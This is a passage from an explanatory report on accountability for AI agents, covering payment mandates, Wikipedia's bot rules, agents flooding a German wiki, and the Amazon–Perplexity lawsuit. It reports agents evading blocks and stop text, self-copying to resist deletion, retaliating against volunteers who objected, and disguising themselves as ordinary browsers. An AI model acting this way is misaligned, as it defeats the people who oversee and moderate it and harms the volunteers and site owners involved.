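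AP2 calls the signed records "mandates". A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these particular items. A Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. Both rely on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key.

Suppose Priya wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 and expects to be asleep when they go on sale. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a sequence that would work like this:

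1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which contain Priya's limits but no specific tickets.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no AI model involved, shows her the limits and obtains her approval. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
3. When the sale starts, the merchant puts together an order with exact seats and a price, and signs it.
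4. The agent creates two "closed" mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. They contain a hash of the order, a short code computed from its text that would change if anyone altered a seat or a price.
5. The merchant checks the order against Priya's limits, and her wallet provider does the same for the payment. If everything matches, the payment goes through and both sides issue signed receipts.

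If Priya is awake, she sees the final order and approves it herself, so no open mandates are necessary.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to carry out every check. The agent may not move on to another order under the same mandates unless it has received a rejection of the first, which prevents it from buying two tickets from each of five sellers. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

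These steps check Priya's permission thoroughly but include no objection window, so the payment can go through as soon as the agent has signed. Under the earlier AP2 version 0.1, however, a merchant who finds the request unclear can insist that the customer return and choose. In that document's concert example, three kinds of seat fit the request, and the merchant can either ask the customer to pick one or sell the cheapest tickets that qualify. The merchant alone decides whether to halt the purchase in this way.

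In a dispute, an adjudicator can recompute the hashes to check that the mandates, the order and the receipts belong together, then use them as evidence of what the customer and each company saw. Version 0.1 gives two examples in which an agent picks the wrong item. If the customer approved a basket with blue shoes instead of red ones, the signed basket supports the merchant. If the agent bought the blue shoes on its own despite a signed instruction to buy red ones, comparing the instruction with the purchase record reveals the error. The protocol supplies this evidence but does not decide who pays, since each payment network sets its own liability rules. Version 0.2 also does not specify how long companies must keep the records or how someone in a dispute would obtain them.

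### When the agent keeps to its limits

The mandates help less when an agent follows every instruction and still buys the wrong thing. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the customer's limits, but with a one-hour layover in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. The price, route and date are correct, so the signed records would show a proper purchase of a ticket that the customer probably can't use.

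The customer could argue that a usable ticket was an unspoken condition. Goodwin expects such disputes to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Version 0.1 of AP2 would help a little, because its mandate for absent customers can include the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. If that text read "a connection with enough time to change planes", the customer would have a strong case. If it repeated only the price and the date, it would not settle the dispute.

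More detailed mandates could prevent some of these mistakes. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limits if they define a method for checking each one. A two-hour minimum layover is easy to check, but "as close as possible to the stage" is not, because it depends on what else was for sale. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable doubted that consumers would fully understand what they were agreeing to. They expected conversations with agents to become more open-ended, which would make the agreement even less clear. Goodwin suggests extra confirmation for unusual merchants or amounts, but notes that asking customers to review the terms of every purchase would make agents less attractive.

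A mandate could make matters worse for Ben. If Ana had signed one for "two seats on an earlier flight, at most €40 extra", the airline would have strong evidence that the change was authorised, even though Ben had not signed it. AP2 gives him no role. In principle, a developer could add a limit that allows the agent to change a booking only if every named passenger has signed. The airline's ordinary code could check this as easily as it checks a price.

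### Where banks and regulators stood in late 2026

US law protects consumers differently depending on how an agent pays. Goodwin explains that if a consumer gives an agent the credentials for a bank account or debit card, the law presumes that the agent's payments are authorised, even when the agent exceeds what the consumer intended. With a credit card, the consumer can also dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The card issuer then credits the consumer, and in practice the merchant bears the loss, even if it delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

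PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 13 November that JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents that shop with a card number supplied by the customer. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. JPMorgan had also restricted services that use customers' login details to give agents access to bank accounts. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios had reported that some agents appeared to exceed their customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this. Blocking agents prevents such errors but also stops purchases that customers want.

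The card networks chose to allow agent payments under certain conditions. Visa requires companies that offer them to register, verify the customer's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records, according to Goodwin. Adams (2026) reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard were also working with the payment company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. Mastercard told Payments Dive in April that customers should expect the same fraud protection and dispute resolution whether a person or an agent pays. Visa's chief executive said that the company's rules would evolve as the technology matured.

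American Express went further on 14 April 2026, when it promised to protect cardholders from charges that result from an agent's error. Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the promise covers US cards and only agents registered with the company. The agent must send American Express the purchase request that the customer approved, and an error qualifies if the purchase deviates from that request. The customer must first try to return the goods, if possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable costs that result directly from the error.

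A customer who asked for red shoes and got blue ones would have a good claim. A customer who asked for the "best" shoes might not, because the company may reject claims based on subjective requests. The passenger with the one-hour layover might also fail, because nothing in the request ruled out that ticket. The promise is valuable for clear mistakes, but it excludes many of the cases that the signed records also cannot settle.

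The company described this as a future protection. In December it extended its first product for agent purchases, a wallet inside OpenAI's ChatGPT, to more US subscribers. Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reports that the customer checks the final basket and confirms every purchase, and that the card's usual benefits and protections apply. She does not mention the cover for agent errors. Because the customer confirms each purchase, American Express could argue that the final basket is the approved request, which would leave few errors to cover.

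No regulator had settled who should pay. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. That would put the losses on the companies best able to improve the agents, but it was one official's opinion, not a rule. In the UK, the Treasury had signalled that its coming reform of payment law would cover agents, and firms expected guidance from the FCA. Participants at the June roundtable pointed out that the law had no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent.

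### Where the comparison with payments stops

Payment rules mostly protect the person who pays and the person who gets paid, and Ben is neither. Ana paid the fee for the earlier flight, so Ben's bank has nothing to reverse. If Ana disputed the charge and won, she would get her fee back, but Ben could still be without a seat. The false homicide tip in Philadelphia involved no payment.

Money is also unusually easy to give back. Priya can be repaid with any $300, and her bank can spare her the charge while it investigates. Nobody can give Ben a seat on a flight that has already left, so he depends much more than Priya does on stopping the change in time.

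Easy reversal also attracts false claims. A customer who received an item can say it never came, and one who regrets a purchase can blame the agent. Goodwin warns of buyer's remorse presented as a legal dispute, and agents make blaming the agent more plausible because the customer often didn't choose the item. Merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties, and their payment processors may drop them, so false claims can cost a small shop more than the value of the goods.

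It is hard to say how common such claims are, partly because many of the published estimates come from companies that sell dispute services to merchants and benefit if the problem looks large. Chargeback counts do not resolve this, because they record only the reason the customer gave, which may be false. For example, a parent whose child bought a game without asking and a customer who wants to keep a pair of shoes without paying may both report an unauthorised charge.

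Signed mandates make it harder for customers to deny purchases they approved, but they also count against an honest customer who approved something without understanding it. Payment systems also guard against false disputes by letting only the account holder dispute a charge, and the bank already knows who that is. An agent that receives an objection to a flight change or an edited web page often has no record of who is entitled to object, so it must first work out whether the person has any connection to the matter.

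## How wikis stop automated editors

A wiki is a website whose pages readers can edit in their browser. On Wikipedia, the largest wiki, almost anyone can undo an edit, including one made by someone else's software, without having to show that it affects them. Volunteers have run automated editors there since 2002 and have developed detailed rules for stopping one that goes wrong.

In 2026, AI agents tested those rules. Other agents filled a much smaller wiki, where a single moderator tried to keep up with them.

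### The rules for bots

Wikipedia's volunteers call an automated editor a bot. As of May 2024, English Wikipedia's bot policy requires a bot's operator to get approval for each task before the bot begins it. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, decides on these requests. Other language editions can have their own rules.

Suppose Mei writes a bot that replaces dead links in articles with links to archived copies. She files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, how often it will run and how fast. Owen, who looks after the articles on lighthouses, points out that several small museums take their websites offline every winter, so the bot would treat their links as dead. Mei changes the bot to wait four months before it replaces a link. Owen was able to object before the bot made any edits, even though he owns neither the bot nor the articles.

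A member of the group then approves a short trial, during which Mei has to review the edits and fix any mistakes. If the trial goes well and other editors support the task, the group approves it and the account gets a "bot" flag. By default, the flag hides the bot's edits from the public list of recent changes, so fewer people see them. Partly for that reason, under the policy, operators should run all but the most urgent tasks slowly enough for others to review the edits. The usual maximum is 20 edits a minute.

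Mei has to run the bot from a separate account whose name marks it as automated, and the account's page has to identify her as the operator. She must repair any damage the bot does and answer questions promptly and politely. She must answer on Wikipedia, because an email could reveal who is asking. Under the policy, operators should not answer from the bot's account.

If the bot later replaces a working link in one of Owen's articles, he has several ways to respond.

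| Control | Who can use it | Effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing the edit | Anyone who can edit the page | Restores the earlier text | Wikipedia's page history |
| Opt-out tag | Anyone who can edit the page | Keeps the bot off that page | The bot's software |
| Message to the operator | Any editor | Whatever the operator agrees to change | The operator |
| Stop button | Usually any editor | Halts the task or the whole bot | The bot's software |
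| Block | Administrators, on their own initiative or at an editor's request | Prevents the account from editing | Wikipedia's servers |
| Re-examination | Any editor can request it | Can revoke the approval or add conditions | A public discussion |

The opt-out tag is a short piece of code in the page's source text. The bot looks for it before editing and skips the page if it is there. A different tag shows that someone is rewriting a page, and a bot may ignore it if nobody has edited the page for two hours. With one kind of stop button, the bot regularly checks a particular wiki page and halts if someone has changed the setting there. The operator can ask for limits on who may edit that page, so that vandals can't switch the bot off.

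The policy recommends these features but does not require them, and they work only if the bot's code checks for them. A block works regardless of the bot's code, because Wikipedia's servers refuse the account's edits. Under the policy, people should try the stop button before requesting a block, unless the matter is urgent, and should tell the operator about the request. A block can also stop other bots, because many share a hosting service. To prevent this, an administrator may have to switch off the setting that extends a block to other accounts at the same internet address.

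On Wikipedia, who can undo a bot's edits or block it depends on how much disruption a mistake would cause. Almost anyone can undo an edit, because another editor can restore it in seconds if the objection was wrong. A mistaken block would halt all of the bot's useful work, so only administrators can impose one.

### The TomWikiAssist case

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist was writing about AI safety and long-term forecasting on the English Wikipedia. It belonged to an agent that ran on Anthropic's model Claude and used OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without supervision. Bryan Jacobs, the technology chief of a financial firm, operated the agent. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), he said important material was missing from Wikipedia and he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it.

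According to *The Interrogation*, a post on the agent's own blog (TomWikiAssist, 2026), Jacobs set a general direction and the agent chose the articles. Jacobs did not review the edits before they appeared. The agent created several new articles, including one on Long Bets.

*TomWikiAssist*, from The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, gives the fullest account of what followed. Volunteers check every new article, and on 6 March they flagged the agent's writing as AI-generated. The agent soon replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page saying so and accepting responsibility for checking its sources. But it had no approval to run as a bot, and a rule already barred people from using AI to write new articles from scratch.

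An editor then posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude and make the agent stop. The agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. The owner of a blocked account can normally still appeal by writing on the account's talk page, where other editors leave it messages.

Within a week, the editor who had blocked the agent asked on that page what its purpose was, in case it was still active. The agent answered at length a day later and gave the full name of its supposed operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing its editors' identities, and nobody could be sure whether the agent had exposed a real person or made up the name. An editor posted the stop text again, but this time the agent kept writing.

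The agent responded with a complaint headed "Conduct concerns". It accused an editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and described the stop text as harassment and the questions about its operator as an attack on a private individual. The block kept the agent off the noticeboard where editors report misconduct, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing a complaint there. The agent then lost access to its talk page as well.

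On 12 March the agent published its blog post, in which it called the block "fair" but objected to the editors' questions. The post did not mention the complaint. The agent also wrote about the dispute on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents.

Accounts differ on whether the stop text ever worked. Gizmodo reported that it did not, and the agent wrote in its post that such text does not affect its responses. The Wikipedian says it worked the first time and failed the second. The editor named in the complaint had found evidence in the public records of the agent's code that the operator changed the code between the two attempts. The Wikipedian's account explains more, but the agent's silence after the first attempt is weak evidence by itself because the agent was blocked soon afterwards.

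In either version, the text no longer worked by the second attempt, while the block still did. The operator could change how his agent handled text, but he could not change what Wikipedia's servers accepted from its account. (Whether an agent should obey such text from a stranger is a separate question.)

### Asking for a review and attacking the objector

TomWikiAssist or its operator, Jacobs, could fairly ask for a review of the block. Wikipedia has a procedure for appealing blocks and a noticeboard for disputes over bot approvals. Under the bot policy, Jacobs should have made the case himself. He called the ban an overreaction, and other editors could have weighed his reasons against those of the editor who imposed it.

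He would probably have lost. Except in rare cases, the policy bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, including spelling and grammar corrections. An agent that writes whole articles makes context-dependent choices in almost every sentence. It would also struggle to give the required precise description of its task, because it picks its own topics.

Part of the agent's complaint was a legitimate request for review. If an editor broke the civility rules, an uninvolved person could look into it, whoever raised the matter. But asking who runs a bot is hardly a personal attack when the policy requires every bot to identify its operator. The agent also treated an objection as an offence when it described the attempt to stop it as harassment.

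The posts elsewhere were less defensible because they took the dispute to places where Wikipedia's editors had no say and made it about the people who had objected. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes several such blog posts. Jacobs told the outlet that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the decision to continue the argument may have been partly his.

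Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that another OpenClaw agent went further after Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, rejected its code. The agent published an article attacking him by name and accusing him of discrimination, and later apologised. Even after an apology, a volunteer who expects a public attack after each refusal may let the next bad contribution through.

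People often criticise Wikipedia in public, and an agent's operator is free to do so too. According to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*, the editor Benedikt Kristinsson even found the agent's posts useful for planning defences against rogue AI. But Jacobs would have had to write a post in his own time and under his own name. An agent can produce any number of posts with almost no effort, while the editors it writes about have to answer in their spare time. A reasonable rule would let the agent ask for a review once, through the site's own channel, and leave any public argument to its operator.

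On 20 March Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter guideline, which prohibits using AI to generate or rewrite article text, except to suggest improvements to an editor's own writing or help with translation. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Gadget Review. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the guideline, said an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do more damage than a human with the same tools (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). David Lovett, another veteran editor, thought the guideline was still not strict enough.

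A rule against AI text works only if someone recognises the text. Lebleu told reporters that editors "got pretty lucky with this one operating in the open". On 19 March editors had reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings before an administrator blocked it. In a discussion that began in February, some editors argued that an older rule against editing like a bot already covers agents, whatever software they use. Others replied that an agent can avoid notice by editing as slowly as a person. If disclosed agents are blocked anyway, an operator who wants the edits to survive also has a reason not to disclose the agent.

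### One moderator and 17,000 edits

In the early summer of 2026, AI agents used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that is about 25 years old, as a message board for roughly two months. Fortune (2026) attributes this finding to the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. The wiki let visitors edit its pages, but it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

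eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the researchers found about 18,000 posts across the sites they examined, including roughly 17,000 edits on DseWiki, while Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. Almost all the DseWiki edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and some accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher". OpenAI has acknowledged the activity on DseWiki.

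The first posts appeared on 24 May, and the wiki's moderator noticed them on 2 June. He took them for spam and deleted them. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, based on the researchers' report, the activity surged on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. On 19 June they detected that someone was removing pages and started making backup copies.

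By then the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day, according to Business Today (2026). The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports that the agents added as many as 400 new entries on some days, when his backlog would have grown by about 300. He worked through the pages one at a time every evening for six weeks, spending tens of hours in total. If he started on 2 June, he was still cleaning up almost two weeks after the last posts.

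He could undo the agents' work by deleting their pages, but he could not stop them from writing more. An account name mentioned OpenAI but did not identify an operator he could write to, and there was no stop button. Once the agents began making copies, his deletions also prompted them to create new pages.

The activity dropped to zero on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison writes that this was "presumably" because OpenAI shut the agents down. The technology site tbreak reports that the researchers saw repeated visits to the wiki by OpenAI employees after the activity began, but it doesn't say when, so the visits are consistent with Willison's explanation but don't confirm it. The moderator's weeks of deletion had not stopped the agents, but OpenAI ran them and had the power to stop them.

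A speed limit would not have saved him, because the 13,000 edits in the busiest week average about 1.3 a minute, far below the 20 a minute that Wikipedia normally allows a single bot. Wikipedia can cope with faster bots because it has thousands of volunteers and approves the bots in advance. Even so, its editors worry about falling behind. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that when editors gave administrators the power to delete certain AI-generated articles quickly, one editor explained that producing bogus content at speed is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

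Other small sites may have had the same problem to a lesser extent. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites* (2026) appeared on 9 September. A day later, Axios's *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds are a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation. The volunteers can read what the agents wrote but usually can't tell which company ran them.

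### What Wikimedia found in its own records

Reports like these led the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, to search its systems for similar activity. It published the results on 5 October 2026 in a statement that Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes at length. The foundation believes that agents operated by OpenAI edited its wikis without approval, tried and failed to break into a note-taking tool that it hosts, and sent millions of automated requests to its servers. It found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

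Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which ordinary readers do not see. The English bot policy allows a very small number of such tests without approval, so some of them might have been acceptable if a person had taken responsibility for them. A few other edits changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation considers those potentially malicious. Editors can undo all of these changes.

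Nobody can undo the load that the requests put on the servers. The foundation says the requests "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May of the query service for Wikidata, a free database that supplies facts to Wikipedia. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. A researcher whose query failed could only try again later.

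OpenAI had not confirmed any of this by mid-October. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the company thanked the foundation for its detailed findings and said the two were analysing the activity together. OpenAI's own investigation could not verify that its agents contributed to the outage, so that link is uncertain. The attribution of the edits is based on the foundation's judgment.

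The foundation published its findings almost five months after the outage, even though the edits had been in public page histories the whole time. Those histories show which account made an edit but not which company was behind it, and they don't record visitors who only read pages, so the foundation's staff had to work that out from internal records. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, quotes the foundation's complaint that the burden of dealing with AI companies' failures "is falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations". DseWiki's moderator would have had even less chance of tracing the source alone.

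The foundation asked AI companies to run their systems so that website owners can easily identify them and choose how they interact with a site. Wikipedia already requires this of bots, which must use separate accounts and get approval before they run. But if an operator ignores these rules, Wikipedia has to find the agent before it can enforce them.

### Private email and bookings

Undoing an edit is easy because Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page available to restore. A booking can be harder to undo because another passenger can buy Ben's seat on the afternoon flight once Ana's agent gives it up.

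An email is harder still to reverse. Some mail services let the sender cancel a message for a few seconds, but after that the recipient has a copy. If an agent mistakenly tells Ben's employer that he has asked for Friday off, it can send a correction, but the employer may already have given his shift to someone else. Wikipedia has a milder form of this problem, because an editor can remove a false sentence but cannot reach the people who have already read it.

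Wikipedia's page histories also let people discover edits they had no part in. With an email, only the sender, the recipient and the services that carry it have a record, so Ben would not see the message to his employer unless someone forwarded it. Publishing everyone's mail so that affected people could check it would do far more harm than the occasional mistaken message. The same is true of flight bookings, since a public log would tell strangers when Ben is away from home. Instead, an agent would have to notify only the few people its action concerns.

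Those few people also have to do the work that Wikipedia spreads over thousands of volunteers. Any of them might notice a bad article, even without being an expert on its topic. But a thousand people could examine Ben's new booking and find nothing wrong, so if he is asleep when the notice arrives, nobody else will object for him.

AI agents can also send people more email than they can handle. A post on the blog AI Weirdness warns that people who let agents contact others without supervision risk harassing them, and mentions six emails a minute as a mild case. The recipient can block the sender, much as an administrator blocks a bot, but this doesn't help anyone else the messages are about.

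Some of Wikipedia's controls work without a crowd or a public log. Owen's opt-out tag protects a page even when he isn't watching, as long as the bot checks for it. An airline could similarly offer Ben a ticket setting that prevents anyone from changing his seat until he agrees. If the airline's system enforced it, the setting would work whatever software Ana's agent used, just as the block on TomWikiAssist did. But Ben would have to switch it on before he knew of any planned change. And if a storm threatened the afternoon flight while he slept, Ana could not move him to an earlier one.

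## When a website tells an agent to leave

Wikipedia can shut out an agent because its servers refuse edits from a blocked account. Amazon had more trouble blocking Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent made by the AI company Perplexity. The agent shopped through customers' Amazon accounts and looked like an ordinary browser to Amazon's servers. Amazon therefore sent a legal letter and then sued. Few affected parties can spend more on lawyers, so its case is a good indication of the most that legal action can achieve.

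### How Comet shops

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose Priya is logged in to Amazon and asks the Assistant to buy a desk lamp for less than $40. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which lamp to click on. Priya's browser carries out the instruction by contacting Amazon, and the process repeats. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, which describes the company's legal brief, Amazon's own expert conceded that Perplexity's computers sent no direct requests to Amazon. The court later decided the appeal on that point.

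Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser. Amazon's complaint alleges that Perplexity's Comet browser sent the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not tell whether the user or the agent was clicking. Amazon wanted a string that identified the agent and said this would let it block the agent, which gave Perplexity a strong reason to refuse.

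### An order that never took effect

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in Amazon's store. HaystackID, which manages electronic evidence for lawsuits, cites the complaint in reporting that Amazon pressed Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025. Amazon also blocked Comet's digital fingerprint, the technical traits by which a site can recognise a browser. Perplexity then released an update that evaded the block, according to *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

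On 31 October Amazon sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity answered with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation". Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November in a federal court in California.

Such a letter can change the recipient's legal position even though it is not a court order. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains the precedent, a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that a platform can revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. If the company keeps accessing the platform after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, it violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Amazon argued that Perplexity was in the same position as Power Ventures.

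Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case continues. It had to show that it would probably win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favoured it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Judge Maxine Chesney granted the request on 9 March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found customers' permission was not enough because Amazon had not given its own.

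The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts to do so. It also partly reversed what the agents had already done, by requiring Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained this way. But Chesney delayed the order for seven days to let Perplexity appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect. The pause lasted until the court ruled on the appeal, so the injunction never kept Comet out of the store.

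### The Ninth Circuit ruling

On 4 August three judges unanimously lifted the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

This did not settle the case, because a company counts as a person under the statute and can use a tool to break into a computer. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes the difficult part as working out which person accessed the computer. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Amazon likewise argued that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, which would mean that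 Perplexity accessed the computers.

The court rejected that view. It relied on a 2021 Supreme Court decision, Van Buren v. United States, which describes access as entering a computer system or part of one. Priya's browser enters Amazon's system. Perplexity sees screenshots and sends instructions, but the court found that doing this alone is not entry. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) gives two further reasons. Courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused, and a ruling against Perplexity could have exposed users to prosecution for helping it get in. The judges reached the same result under California's computer crime law.

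The judges also found little evidence of irreparable harm. Amazon said that the Assistant made shopping on its site worse, but they expected customers who chose an agent to blame the agent for that. Amazon's expert could not fully replicate the security risks the company described.

The judges stressed that the ruling was narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns developers that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a website directly from its maker's servers. Priya could ask two agents for the same lamp and get it from both, while only one of their makers risked breaking the hacking law. Neither she nor Amazon would necessarily know which maker that was. The distinction is a sensible reading of the word "access", but it has little to do with how an agent affects the site.

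### The site's claim and the shopper's claim

Amazon set out its general position in September 2026, during a similar dispute with Meta over an agent called Muse. A spokesperson quoted in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) said that apps that buy from other businesses should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which she said owe restaurants the same.

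Sites have good reasons to want to know when an agent is using them. If an agent starts ordering the wrong size of shoe for thousands of customers, a shop that can recognise the agent can pause those orders and contact its maker, but if the agent appears only as a Chrome browser, the shop has to investigate each complaint separately. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said in its launch announcement that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods and that these go into secure storage.

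Priya claims she may already do everything she asks the Assistant to do. She has an account, and Amazon lets her look at lamps and buy them. Perplexity argues that sending an agent is no different from opening a browser and visiting the site, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also supported this side. It argues on its website that users operate the tool and that the CFAA should not apply to the company that built it. An agent could matter more to a customer who has trouble using a mouse than it does to Priya.

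Amazon's objection also serves its commercial interests. An agent buying a lamp ignores the advertisements and suggestions that a person would see while shopping. Perplexity accused Amazon of using its market power to stifle competition. If a dominant shop could exclude any agent it chose, it could keep out those that help customers compare prices and admit only its own.

A rule could require agents to identify themselves without letting large sites exclude them at will. Perplexity could then disclose that the Assistant is an agent without losing access to the store, and Amazon could trace a faulty agent. Amazon would have to point to a specific harm before turning an agent away, much as a British bank needs reasonable grounds to delay a suspicious payment. This rule would be too strict for a hobby site such as DseWiki, whose moderator should not have to prove harm before closing it to machines.

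Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, sees no easy answer. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), he accepts that server operators must be able to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more control than they need. He also worries that people could break the law by accident if they had to check for permission before every visit. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Comet should have identified its agent, because the question became irrelevant once the court found that Perplexity was not the one accessing Amazon.

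### A lawsuit as a way to halt an agent

Amazon got its injunction 129 days after sending a cease-and-desist letter, and about six months after first approaching Perplexity's chief executive in September. The appeal ruling came nine months after the lawsuit began. Ben had a few hours at most to save his seat. A lawsuit can stop an agent from repeating an action for years, but it is far too slow to stop a single purchase or booking.

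Suing is also expensive. SCC Online lists eleven lawyers for the two companies in the appeal alone. DseWiki's moderator would have had to find a lawyer, work out whom to sue and, for a claim like Amazon's, show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Ben could not have used the hacking law, because nobody gained access to his computer.

An injunction like Chesney's directly restrains the company it names, but restrains the software only indirectly. It would not have stopped Priya from sending another company's agent to Amazon, so Amazon had to start again when Meta launched Muse. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from the agent, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September, and users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the store's conditions of use. Bishop (2026) reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse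 AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. A technical block takes effect much faster than a court order, but Comet's developer had already got round one with an update.

The ruling also makes it more likely that websites will direct their objections at users. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which its customers have agreed to. Amazon could close Priya's account, or even sue her. HaystackID notes that Techdirt's Mike Masnick compares this prospect to the recording industry's lawsuits against its own customers. Amazon sent its letter to Perplexity, so Priya might not have learned of the objection until she faced the consequences. The message to Muse users is fairer in this respect because it reaches the person who gave the instruction and can withdraw it.

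If Amazon sued Priya, both sides might be unable to establish what the agent had done. Perplexity keeps part of the record on its servers and says it automatically deletes screenshots within 30 days. HaystackID points out that a customer's duty to preserve evidence does not stop an AI company from deleting its own records. Priya could therefore be responsible for a purchase even though she never saw the agent's steps and can no longer obtain a record of them.

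Amazon has continued its case against Perplexity, and on 18 August it asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. The court turned down Amazon's latest bid on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

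A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails. The company hiQ collected public data from LinkedIn. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking law, but later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ. Amazon may find it harder to win a contract claim if Perplexity can show that only its users, and not the company, agreed to the store's terms.

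### What robots.txt can and cannot do

A site owner can also state a refusal in a form that software can read, usually in robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. The method dates from 1994, when site owners wanted to guide crawlers, the programs that search engines use to collect pages in bulk. The owner specifies one crawler, or all of them, and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. For example, an owner can use the lines "User-agent: ShopBot" and "Disallow: /checkout/" to ask ShopBot to stay away from the checkout pages.

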